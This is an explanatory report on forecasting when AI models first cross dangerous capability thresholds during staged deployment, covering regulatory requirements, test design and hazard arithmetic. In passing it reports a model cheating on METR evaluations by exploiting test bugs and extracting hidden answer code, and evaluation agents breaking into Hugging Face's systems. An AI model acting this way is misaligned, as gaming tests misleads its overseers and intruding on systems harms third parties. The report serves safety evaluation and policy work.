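# Reporting the Probability That an AI System First Crosses a Capability Threshold During Staged Deployment

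## Capability thresholds, staged release and the forecasts developers are asked for

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The ability might be breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Companies that train the most advanced models write these thresholds into their safety policies and test new models against them. Safeguards take months to build, so these companies and their regulators want to know in advance how likely a model is to reach a threshold, and when. Companies usually release models in stages, first to a few users and later to many, and the forecasts have to account for this.

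Such a forecast relies mainly on two figures. The period probability is the chance, judged now, that the threshold is first crossed within a given period or stage. For example, a gardener in August might give a 30% chance that the autumn's first frost comes in the last two weeks of October. The cumulative probability is the chance that the crossing has happened by a given date, as when the same gardener gives a 45% chance of a frost by 31 October. A threshold has only one first crossing for any given set of models, just as an autumn has only one first frost, however many follow.

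### Why thresholds and stages go together

OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023, in its Preparedness Framework. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it wanted a guide for spotting progress in capability and for planning what to do as new abilities emerged. Planning early is useful because a company that waits until a finished model is ready for release to decide how much protection is enough will decide under commercial pressure.

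METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote a sample policy for an imaginary developer, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It sets one cyber threshold at a model that can solve, half of the time, offensive security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must be able to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft by most malicious attackers. Before offering it to outside customers, the developer must also check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced cyber functions and watch for criminal use. For a separate threshold on automating AI research, the policy adds duties the developer must meet before its own staff may use the model.

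So a single threshold can have several deadlines. The earliest falls before the model has been trained, when developers have nothing to test and can only forecast.

Staged deployment means releasing a model in phases, each with its own users, tools, safeguards and length. In the common pattern METR's specimen describes, the developer keeps the weights in-house, admits vetted users first, and widens access as it learns from monitoring real use. Internal use also counts as a stage. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

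A model can also cross a threshold well after its training has ended. New tools, a larger computing budget or more skilful users may draw out an ability that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises its practices for regulators, treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. In the November 2025 revision of its specimen, METR likewise says that the developer should run fresh checks before giving new teams access to a model or giving the model new tools.

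Thresholds differ between companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published policies, notes that each policy takes its own approach to risk and that some are very different from the rest. Readers therefore cannot simply take the probability that one company's model will cross that company's threshold and apply it to another company.

### Astra, August to September 2026

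OpenAI's model Astra is the clearest recent case. OpenAI distinguishes High from Critical capability in cybersecurity, and it had been treating models as High since February 2026. A model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

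On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that view the night before, drawing on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments. Without waiting to settle the question, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security controls, and it put monitors on every use in which the model acts through tools, including training and evaluation. It also said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

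By 1 September, OpenAI had designated Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. On these, Astra got its own code to run far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox once the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system administrator privileges.

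This evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Axios covered the designation the same day in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, but it relied on the company's briefing and blog post and did not add an independent test.

Astra's release began on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The ordinary version was trained to refuse harmful cyber requests and had monitors that could stop a task. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work at first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Stages can therefore overlap. Astra was heading for general release for most purposes while its cyber functions were still limited to selected testers, so anyone giving a forecast "for the general-release stage" would have to state which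 of the two it covers.

### Three events under one name

Astra's crossing has no single date, because people use the word for at least three different events.

One is the model gaining the ability. Astra gained it at some point in training, but nobody could have recorded the day, because OpenAI's evaluations could only detect the ability once it was there. Even "before 7 August" is an inference, because OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work after a two-week pause that summer and has not said which version of Astra first met the definition.

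A crossing can also be dated by the developer's determination that the model has the ability. For Astra, this gives two candidate dates. In its governance framework, OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule the crossing out, even without direct evidence. By that practice, the crossing dates to 7 August, but by formal designation it dates to 1 September. A July forecast that OpenAI would designate a model Critical by the end of August would have missed by one day, while a forecast that OpenAI would be *unable to rule out* the Critical level by then would have been right with three weeks to spare. A developer that makes a precautionary determination can also record a crossing that never happened.

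The last event is the first use of the ability in the world, or the first harm from it. Astra's two zero-days were flaws in real software, but they were found during an evaluation, and OpenAI set about reporting them to the software's maintainers. An attack on a live target would be a different event, and it may come much later than the determination or not at all, particularly if the safeguards work. When a model refuses a request, the chance of harm falls but the underlying ability doesn't change. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

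Harm can also occur before any model crosses the threshold. Earlier that summer, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that Astra, the first model it designated Critical, was not involved, so the break-in was the work of models it had not placed at that level. A serious AI cyberattack by December can be more or less likely than a model crossing Critical by then, so a 30% chance of the crossing does not imply a 30% chance of an attack.

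The event a forecast should predict depends on the decision it will inform. A company that must secure its weights before a model becomes dangerous needs to know when the model will gain the dangerous capability, even though the company will only observe when it determines that the model has gained it.

### Who asks for the figures

The European Union does, through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted its safety and security chapter, which applies to the makers of the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign must write a safety framework, notify the European Commission's AI Office of it, and keep it up to date. The chapter's text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

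Measure 1.1(2)(c) of that chapter applies to each systemic risk for which a signatory has defined risk tiers, which are levels of risk that companies commonly define by what a model can do. For each of these risks, the signatory must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and it may draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that the signatory produces with other providers. The signatory must also justify the estimate, including its underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

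The phrase "have a model" refers to a model gaining the ability, whether or not the company ever releases it. The phrase "any of their existing models" means that a crossing counts as the first if none of the company's existing models has already made it. But a range such as "late 2027 to 2029" would seem to satisfy the measure without stating a probability, and a reader could not tell whether the company meant a 50% range or a 95% one. A signatory also does not have to break the estimate down by stage of release. However, Measure 1.2 lists user access and development stages among the possible trigger points for lighter evaluations, so a signatory may already be tracking its stages for that purpose.

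METR turned the requirement into a sample form, with the numbers left blank because the developer is imaginary. The section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" has blanks for the percentage chance of developing a model that exceeds the current highest tier within some number of months. It also has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates, by which the forecaster puts the chance of a crossing at 10%, 50% and 90%, and for the justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. This is a clear improvement on a bare range, but all the figures are cumulative, so a reader who wants the chance for one particular quarter, or for the weeks when only selected testers have the model, has to calculate it (the arithmetic comes later).

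The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, so once Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI's published list had no higher cyber tier left to forecast. METR's specimen guards against this problem by having the developer always define at least one tier beyond its models' current abilities.

Signatories and the AI Office discuss such matters in a Signatory Taskforce, which took up forecasting at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, one key topic was how to estimate when AI systems might reach higher levels of capability. Participants also discussed aggregate forecasts, which pool the judgments of several parties. Pooling is attractive because a company forecasting alone has few past crossings to learn from and some reason to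 prefer a reassuring answer. But a pooled forecast often concerns the first model from *any* developer, whereas the measure concerns the signatory's own models. It is at least as likely, and usually more likely, that some developer will cross by a given date than that one named company will, so a company that copied the industry figure into its own framework would normally overstate its own chance.

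The AI Office does not appear to have made any public decision on aggregate forecasts since. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered monitoring after release, clauses that let a company change its safety approach in response to less careful competitors, and web crawlers, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, from the German outlet Digital Magazin, gives much the same agenda and dates the AI Office's own report to 3 August. The AI Office gained its powers to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The requests on safety covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to the summary in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory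 Powers*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets a different commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk.

No developer appears to have published an estimate of the kind the measure describes. OpenAI (2026) released its governance framework on 28 May, and this document is also the public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code. It sets out three tiers for each of cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, but gives no date, range or probability for reaching the next tier. OpenAI may still have made an estimate, since a summary can leave things out and the Code provides for confidential treatment of what signatories send to the AI Office. The Code also says that the AI Office will treat information about a company's future developments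 as subject to change, so a signatory can submit a forecast without committing to it.

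## Deciding what counts as a crossing and how time is counted

Two forecasters can agree about everything a model can do and still give very different probabilities if one counts a single success in a test as a crossing and the other requires the model to succeed nearly every time. Before giving a number, a forecaster should write down whose models count, which event counts, how hard the testers will try, whether safeguards are on, how often the model must succeed, who decides whether a crossing has happened, and what unit of time is used.

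Developers' own thresholds rarely specify all of this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A forecaster who borrows a company's wording will usually have to supply the missing details.

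### Whose models, and which event

Whether a crossing is the first depends on which models are counted. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This was the first crossing among OpenAI's specialised cyber models, since the company had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber only High. A forecast of OpenAI's first Critical model would not count it, because the company had already designated Astra Critical.

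A model's name is not precise enough either. Developers often keep training a model after outsiders begin testing it, and its saved versions, or checkpoints, can differ in ability. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one did markedly better at attacking simulated networks. So the set should cover checkpoints and fine-tuned variants, including any the company never releases.

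The forecaster then chooses whether the event is the ability, the determination, or the first use or harm. A forecast of harm also needs a minimum size. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides one, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

### How hard the testers try, and how they score cheating

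AISI caps each model at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task in its main set of cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap understates what the best models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models can handle.

The set has six tasks that would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. Under the token cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When AISI lifted the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Whether it crosses a threshold of "reliably solves all six" therefore depends on the token budget. A fixed budget is useful for comparing models over time, but a determined attacker can pay for more tokens, so a forecast about the capped test will tend to date the crossing later than models gain the ability.

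The scoring rule can matter even more. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

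METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. The horizon was 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. If a developer had set a threshold at 16 hours, Sol would have crossed it under either alternative but not under METR's usual rule.

The developer must also decide how to treat the uncertainty around each estimate. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 40 hours under the usual rule and from 13 to 11,400 hours with the cheating attempts discarded. If the developer had required the lower end of the interval to exceed 16 hours, Sol would not have met that requirement under either rule. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

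### With or without safeguards

Testing only a version trained to refuse harmful cyber requests could lead evaluators to record no crossing for a model that has the ability. OpenAI measured the Astra results it published on 1 September with the access it planned to give approved defenders, and said the results did not describe the ordinary version. METR received both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one.

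Whether to test a model with or without its safeguards depends on the decision the test will inform. Anyone who steals a model's weights can train the refusals away, so a company deciding how well to guard the weights should test without safeguards. A company that wants to know what an ordinary customer could do with the model should leave the safeguards on and let the testers try to get around them.

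### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt, and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

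Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes out of 10 give an exact 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur only about one time in forty, and at 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare. So Mythos had crossed a threshold of "ever succeeds", had almost certainly not crossed "succeeds 80% of the time", and might have crossed "succeeds half the time".

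If a crossing means that the model ever succeeds, the result depends on how often the testers try. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 independent attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that fixes the number of attempts, the token budget and the test software in advance. A model crosses it when the lower end of the interval for its success rate is above zero. A single success is enough for that, so the rule amounts to "ever succeeds" under fixed test conditions. They argue that no model before 2026 had finished the cyber range even once, and that people will find a threshold between no successes and some successes harder to dispute than one at 5%.

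I expect the right success rate for defining a crossing to depend on the attacker. Someone who can retry easily needs only an occasional success, whereas someone whose failed attempts alert the defenders needs a reliable model. High reliability also takes more testing to establish. After 10 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is only 69%, and raising it above 80% takes 17 successes in a row.

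### Who decides, and what to do with "cannot rule out"

Different testers can get different counts from the same test. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, while Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI's document on the model, report 2 of 10. Whether the model crossed a threshold of three successes would depend on which count the forecaster had agreed to use.

Somebody also has to interpret the wording. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model would "significantly help" those trying to make them. Anterola and colleagues quote the company as conceding that, at face value, "many models already" do, and that this literal reading misses the risk it had in mind. Judgement is needed even where there are measurements. Because its own measurement was too uncertain, METR drew on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and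 the long-run trend to conclude that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

The forecaster should name a person or body whose decision settles whether a crossing has occurred. Company documents may not name one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review determinations and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, which leaves unclear who makes the final decision.

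"Cannot rule out" should have a separate, dated entry in the record, alongside "ruled out" and "determined", so that Astra's designation in September would not overwrite the August finding. The forecaster decides beforehand which entry settles the forecast. The assessors should also record their own probability that the model has the ability, because "cannot rule out" covers anything from a slight suspicion to near certainty. Sometimes they reach that finding mainly because the tests have become too easy to tell strong models apart.

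A precautionary classification can last a long time. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology as a precaution, while stating that it did not have definitive evidence. A forecaster who counts such cases as confirmed crossings will overestimate how often crossings happened.

### Months, versions, stages or uses

Counting time in calendar months suits a company that has to finish its safeguards by a certain date. If the forecast is about what the next round of training will produce, model versions are a better unit, and the forecast still applies if the schedule slips. But the forecaster has to define what counts as a version, since the name Mythos Preview covered at least two checkpoints.

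OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. Forecasts by stage and by month differ when a company holds a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because months pass without the external stage beginning. The list of stages should start with research, because a forecast that covers only external stages leaves out a crossing like Astra's, which OpenAI determined before release.

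Counting uses makes sense for events that happen during a use, such as the first attack on a live target. Two weeks of general release may contain thousands of times as many uses as two weeks with selected testers. But the model does not gain an ability by answering more queries, though more users may discover one it already had. The forecaster should also say whether a use is a query, a run or a whole task, because an agent may make hundreds of queries in one task.

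### A threshold that outsiders can check

AI developers set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", Anthropic's is a doubled rate of progress, and OpenAI's is a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anterola and colleagues propose a more precise common threshold, which is met when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

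To measure progress they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They take a company's new model and an earlier one, and divide the gain in score by the time between the two releases:

r = (new score − old score) / (new release date − old release date)

The threshold is crossed if r is at least five times the baseline rate r₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart. The baseline comes from a fixed past period. If the company kept updating the baseline, a steady acceleration would raise it too, and r/r₀ might never reach five.

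They put Mythos Preview's score at 161 on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's previous leading model was only 61 days older, so they compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out 134 days earlier and scored 145. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year from two older Claude models. This did not count as a crossing, which would have required a score of about 175. Mythos would have crossed if the rule had required only a doubling of the baseline rate.

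A major strength of this calculation is that anyone with the scores and dates can repeat it. It does not show that AI caused the faster progress, since a large purchase of computing power could have the same effect. Anterola and colleagues answer that faster progress is a concern whatever its cause. They also admit that a company could stay below the threshold by delaying a release, because outsiders often don't know when a model first became available internally.

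In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare models by a different shared measure, perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next token. Developers can calculate it throughout training, without waiting for a release. But Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists drawbacks that Pachocki himself names, including that developers use different test data and that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. A threshold based on perplexity alone would therefore miss crossings that come from better reasoning or tools.

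### What a test date reveals

AISI has a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", built around industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the tests AISI reported in April, but in May AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's evidence of the ability first appeared between the two rounds of testing, but the results don't show the day on which Mythos gained it.

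Statisticians call this interval censoring, meaning that the observer knows an event happened between two checks but not exactly when. If the model passes the first test, the observer knows only that the crossing came earlier. If it has failed every test so far, the observer knows only that no crossing has been detected yet. The dates also apply only to the checkpoint tested. Anthropic may already have had the stronger checkpoint while AISI was testing the weaker one, and a test can miss an ability the model has.

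The record of a crossing should include the dates of the last failed test and the first passed test. Using the date of the passed test as the crossing date makes crossings look later than they were. If tests are three months apart and a crossing is equally likely on any day between them, the error averages about six weeks.

Forecasts also need to fit the testing schedule. If a developer tests only in June and December, the chance that it will *detect* a crossing between July and September is zero, however likely the model is to gain the ability in those months. The simplest remedy is to end each forecast period with a test.

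### An example definition

The entries below are for an imaginary developer, Company A, which wants to forecast a cyber threshold for 2027.

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Every checkpoint and fine-tuned variant that Company A trains, released or not. None passed the test before 1 January 2027. |
| Event | Company A's first determination that a model has the ability, dated to the day the passing test ended. |
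| Ability | Completing a fixed 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. |
| Elicitation | 100 million tokens per attempt, with the same agent software throughout the year. |
| Cheating | An attempt that exploits a bug in the test software counts as a failure. |
| Safeguards | Off: no refusal training, filters or monitors that block actions. |
| Reliability | At least 10 successes in 20 attempts. |
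| Who decides | An outside evaluator counts the successes and Company A's safety committee confirms the result. If the committee has not ruled within 14 days, the evaluator's count stands. |
| "Cannot rule out" | Recorded separately, with a date and the evaluator's probability. It does not count as a crossing. |
| Time | Calendar quarters. The record also notes the model's stage: research, internal, selected testers or general release. |
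| Tests | Before a checkpoint enters a new stage, and on the strongest checkpoint in the last week of each quarter. |
| Date of the ability | An interval from the last failed test to the first passed one. |

For the first quarter, the forecaster estimates the chance that, between 1 January and 31 March 2027, a Company A model will for the first time complete the simulated attack in at least 10 of 20 attempts under these conditions.

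## Calculating the chance in each period and the chance by a date

Company A has defined what would count as a crossing in 2027, but "a 30% chance in the third quarter" can still mean two things. It could be a period probability, or it could mean that if Company A reaches 1 July without a crossing, the chance of one by the end of September is 30%. Statisticians call this second, conditional figure the hazard, even when the event is harmless.

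### Three figures from the same counts

*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives a hypothetical example of 100 breast cancer patients, of whom five die in the first year after surgery and ten in the second. The period probability for the second year is 10%, because ten of the original 100 patients die in that year. The hazard for the second year is 10 out of 95, or 10.5%, because only 95 patients are alive when it starts. The cumulative probability of death by the end of the second year is 15 out of 100, or 15%.

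To write this generally, number the periods 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let F(k) be the cumulative probability at the end of period k, with F(0) = 0. Then:

period probability in k = F(k) − F(k−1)

hazard in k, or h(k) = [F(k) − F(k−1)] / [1 − F(k−1)]

F(k) = 1 − [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(k)]

The last line holds because a company reaches the end of period k without a crossing only if it gets through every period up to then without one, and 1 − h is the chance of getting through each period. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) gives the same formulas for predicting how long patients will live.

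A forecaster who has any one of the three sets of figures can calculate the other two. For example, if a developer fills in METR's sample form with a 28% chance of crossing within six months and a 49.6% chance within nine, the chance of first crossing in the last three of those months is the difference, 21.6%. Dividing that by the 72% chance of no crossing in the first six months gives a hazard of 30%.

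The form's percentile dates work the same way. By definition, the crossing has a 40% chance of falling between the 10th and 50th percentile dates. If the 10th percentile date passes without a crossing, and nobody has learned anything else, that chance rises to 40 out of 90, or about 44%.

### A worked year

Suppose Company A's forecaster estimates hazards of 10%, 20%, 30% and 20% for the four quarters of 2027. A company might have a pattern like this if it expected to finish an unusually large training run in the summer.

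| Quarter of 2027 | Chance of no crossing before it | Hazard | Period probability | Cumulative probability by its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 90% | 20% | 18% | 28% |
| Third | 72% | 30% | 21.6% | 49.6% |
| Fourth | 50.4% | 20% | 10.1% | 59.7% |

In each row, the period probability is the chance of no crossing before that period multiplied by the hazard. For example, in 10,000 possible versions of the year, 1,000 have the crossing in the first quarter. Of the 9,000 left, 20%, or 1,800, have it in the second quarter. Of the 7,200 left after that, 2,160 have it in the third quarter, and of the remaining 5,040, 1,008 have it in the fourth. The other 4,032 versions end the year without a crossing.

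Company A would use different columns for different decisions. To decide in January whether to book extra outside evaluators for the summer, it needs the 21.6%. To decide on 1 July whether its security is good enough to continue, it needs the 30%, if it has seen no crossing by then. If its new safeguards won't be ready until 31 December, the chance that they come too late is 59.7%.

### Adding hazards, and mistaking them for period probabilities

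Adding the four hazards gives 80%, which is about 20 percentage points too high. The second quarter's 20% applies only to the 9,000 versions of the year in which Company A has not yet crossed the threshold, but adding it to the first quarter's 10% applies it to all 10,000. Period probabilities can be added because the first crossing can happen in only one quarter.

People may get into the habit of adding hazards because the error is small when the hazards are small. Four quarterly hazards of 1% add up to 4%, close to the correct figure of 3.94%. But four hazards of 30% add up to 120%, when the correct figure is 76%.

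Dividing a hazard evenly among shorter periods also gives the wrong result. A quarterly hazard of 30% corresponds to a hazard of about 11.2% in each month. Three monthly hazards of 10% would give only 27.1% over the quarter.

Another common mistake is to read a hazard as a period probability. For the third quarter, this gives 30% instead of 21.6%. It also hides the difference between the second and fourth quarters, which have the same hazard of 20% but period probabilities of 18% and 10.1%. The fourth quarter's probability is lower because there is almost an even chance that the crossing happens before that quarter begins.

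Mistaking a period probability for a hazard is just as misleading. For a company that has not yet crossed, the chance of crossing falls from 30% to 20% in the autumn. Someone who reads the period probabilities as hazards sees a fall from 21.6% to 10.1% and might think the chance more than halves. A hazard can never be lower than the period probability for the same period, so checking for this catches some of these mix-ups.

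### Monthly rates

Forecasters can add hazards safely if they express them as rates. In continuous time, a hazard is the chance of the event per month (or per day) at a given moment, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding the rates over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the cumulative probability is then

F = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses this formula for the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%.

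The correction hardly matters over a year, when it lowers 12% to 11%, but it grows with time. Gan discusses a proposal to cap each company's existential risk at 1% a month. A company that stayed at the cap for five years would have a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.6, which gives a 45% chance of catastrophe rather than 60%. Rearranging the formula gives H = −ln(1 − F). Gan converts a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months into a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which averages 0.077 a month.

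As Suresh and colleagues explain, a hazard for a whole interval is a conditional probability and so lies between zero and one, whereas a rate has no upper limit. The 30% hazard in Company A's third quarter corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.357 for that quarter. The cumulative hazards for the four quarters sum to 0.908, and 1 − e^(−0.908) gives 59.7% again. Treating the original 10%, 20%, 30% and 20% as rates would instead give 55.1%, so a forecaster who writes "0.3 per quarter" should say whether it is a probability or a rate. The choice of unit also affects the figures for a staged rollout, because some of the hazard may come with each step up in capability rather than with each month.

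### The likeliest quarter and the median

The first crossing is more likely to come in the third quarter than in any other quarter in the table, but the probability is only 21.6%, so there is a 78% chance that it does not come then. The median date, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, falls in the fourth quarter rather than the third. The cumulative probability is 49.6% on 30 September, so the median is around 4 October if the crossing is equally likely on any day of the fourth quarter.

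The most likely quarter for a first crossing and the median quarter can be much further apart. If the hazard were 20% in every quarter, the period probabilities would be 20%, 16%, 12.8% and 10.2%. The first quarter would be the most likely, but the median would still fall in the fourth. Later quarters would have lower probabilities only because the system might already have crossed the threshold, so Company A would be wrong to conclude that the danger was greatest at the start of the year.

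The most likely period also depends on how the forecaster divides the calendar. If Company A kept a model in internal use from January to June and gave it to selected testers from July to September, the chance of a first crossing during the internal stage would be 28%. That stage would become the most likely period, partly because it lasts twice as long as the tester stage, but the median crossing date would still be 4 October.

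Several newspapers confused the median with the most likely year when they reported on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) moved to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because he still considered that year the most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying.

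When the team later published new forecasts, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared the year it had previously considered most likely, 2027, with results based on medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was December 2030. Measuring from 2027 instead of his earlier median of 2028 overstates the change in his forecast by a year. The newspapers weren't entirely to blame, since the project admits it had not made its old medians or its new most likely year very prominent.

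### Leaving room for "never"

The four period probabilities in Company A's table add up to 59.7%, and the other 40.3% is the chance that 2027 ends without a crossing. A survey that asks for these probabilities needs a fifth option for "not in 2027". If a forecaster has to divide 100% among the four quarters alone, the 40.3% must be spread over them. Spreading it in proportion raises the third quarter's probability from 21.6% to 36.2%.

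People can also leave out the same assumption when they quote a date. If a crossing happens in 2027, there is an even chance that it comes by about 8 July, almost three months before the overall median of 4 October. Anyone who quotes the July date has to say that it assumes a crossing in 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) treats whether AGI will arrive and when as separate questions. The institute asked its panelists for the chance that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists by a demanding definition, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

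Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians for different questions may come from different people. On these figures, the chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, so a headline saying that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 would be wrong.

Not crossing by a given date is also different from never crossing. Company A might never cross its threshold if it stops training advanced models, if another company buys it, or if its methods cannot produce the ability. A constant hazard excludes these possibilities because the cumulative probability keeps approaching 100%. At 20% a quarter, it passes 99.9% within eight years. The cumulative probability can level off below 100% only if the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough. If the hazard starts at 20% and halves each quarter,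 the chance of never crossing is about 65%.

A simpler way to allow for the possibility that the system never crosses the threshold is to give that outcome its own probability. A forecaster who puts it at 15% can estimate the cumulative probability by each date assuming the crossing happens eventually, then multiply each estimate by 0.85.

Some percentile dates may not exist if the forecast includes a chance of "never". METR's form includes a field for a 90th percentile date, but with a 15% chance of "never" the cumulative probability can't reach 90%. The forecaster should write "none" instead of picking a distant year.

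Tom Davidson's 2021 forecast of AI timelines, summarised in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), shows how to report a date beyond the forecast's range. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by a given date by multiplying the yearly chances of no AGI and subtracting the result from one. One version of his model allowed for AGI being impossible. The summary gives the 10% date for transformative AI as about 2044, and the 50% and 90% dates only as later than 2100. This format is still a good one, although the experts surveyed in 2026 expect AGI much sooner than Davidson's forecast did.

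### When a cancellation can come first

Cancelling one model would not end Company A's forecast, because the definition covers every checkpoint that the company trains and a different one could still cross. But if a forecast covers only a single named model, and the company stops work on that model and deletes it before it crosses, it can never cross. Statisticians call an event like this cancellation a competing event. Whether an event competes depends on how the forecast defines a crossing. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it prevented a crossing during external release, but the model could still have had the ability internally.

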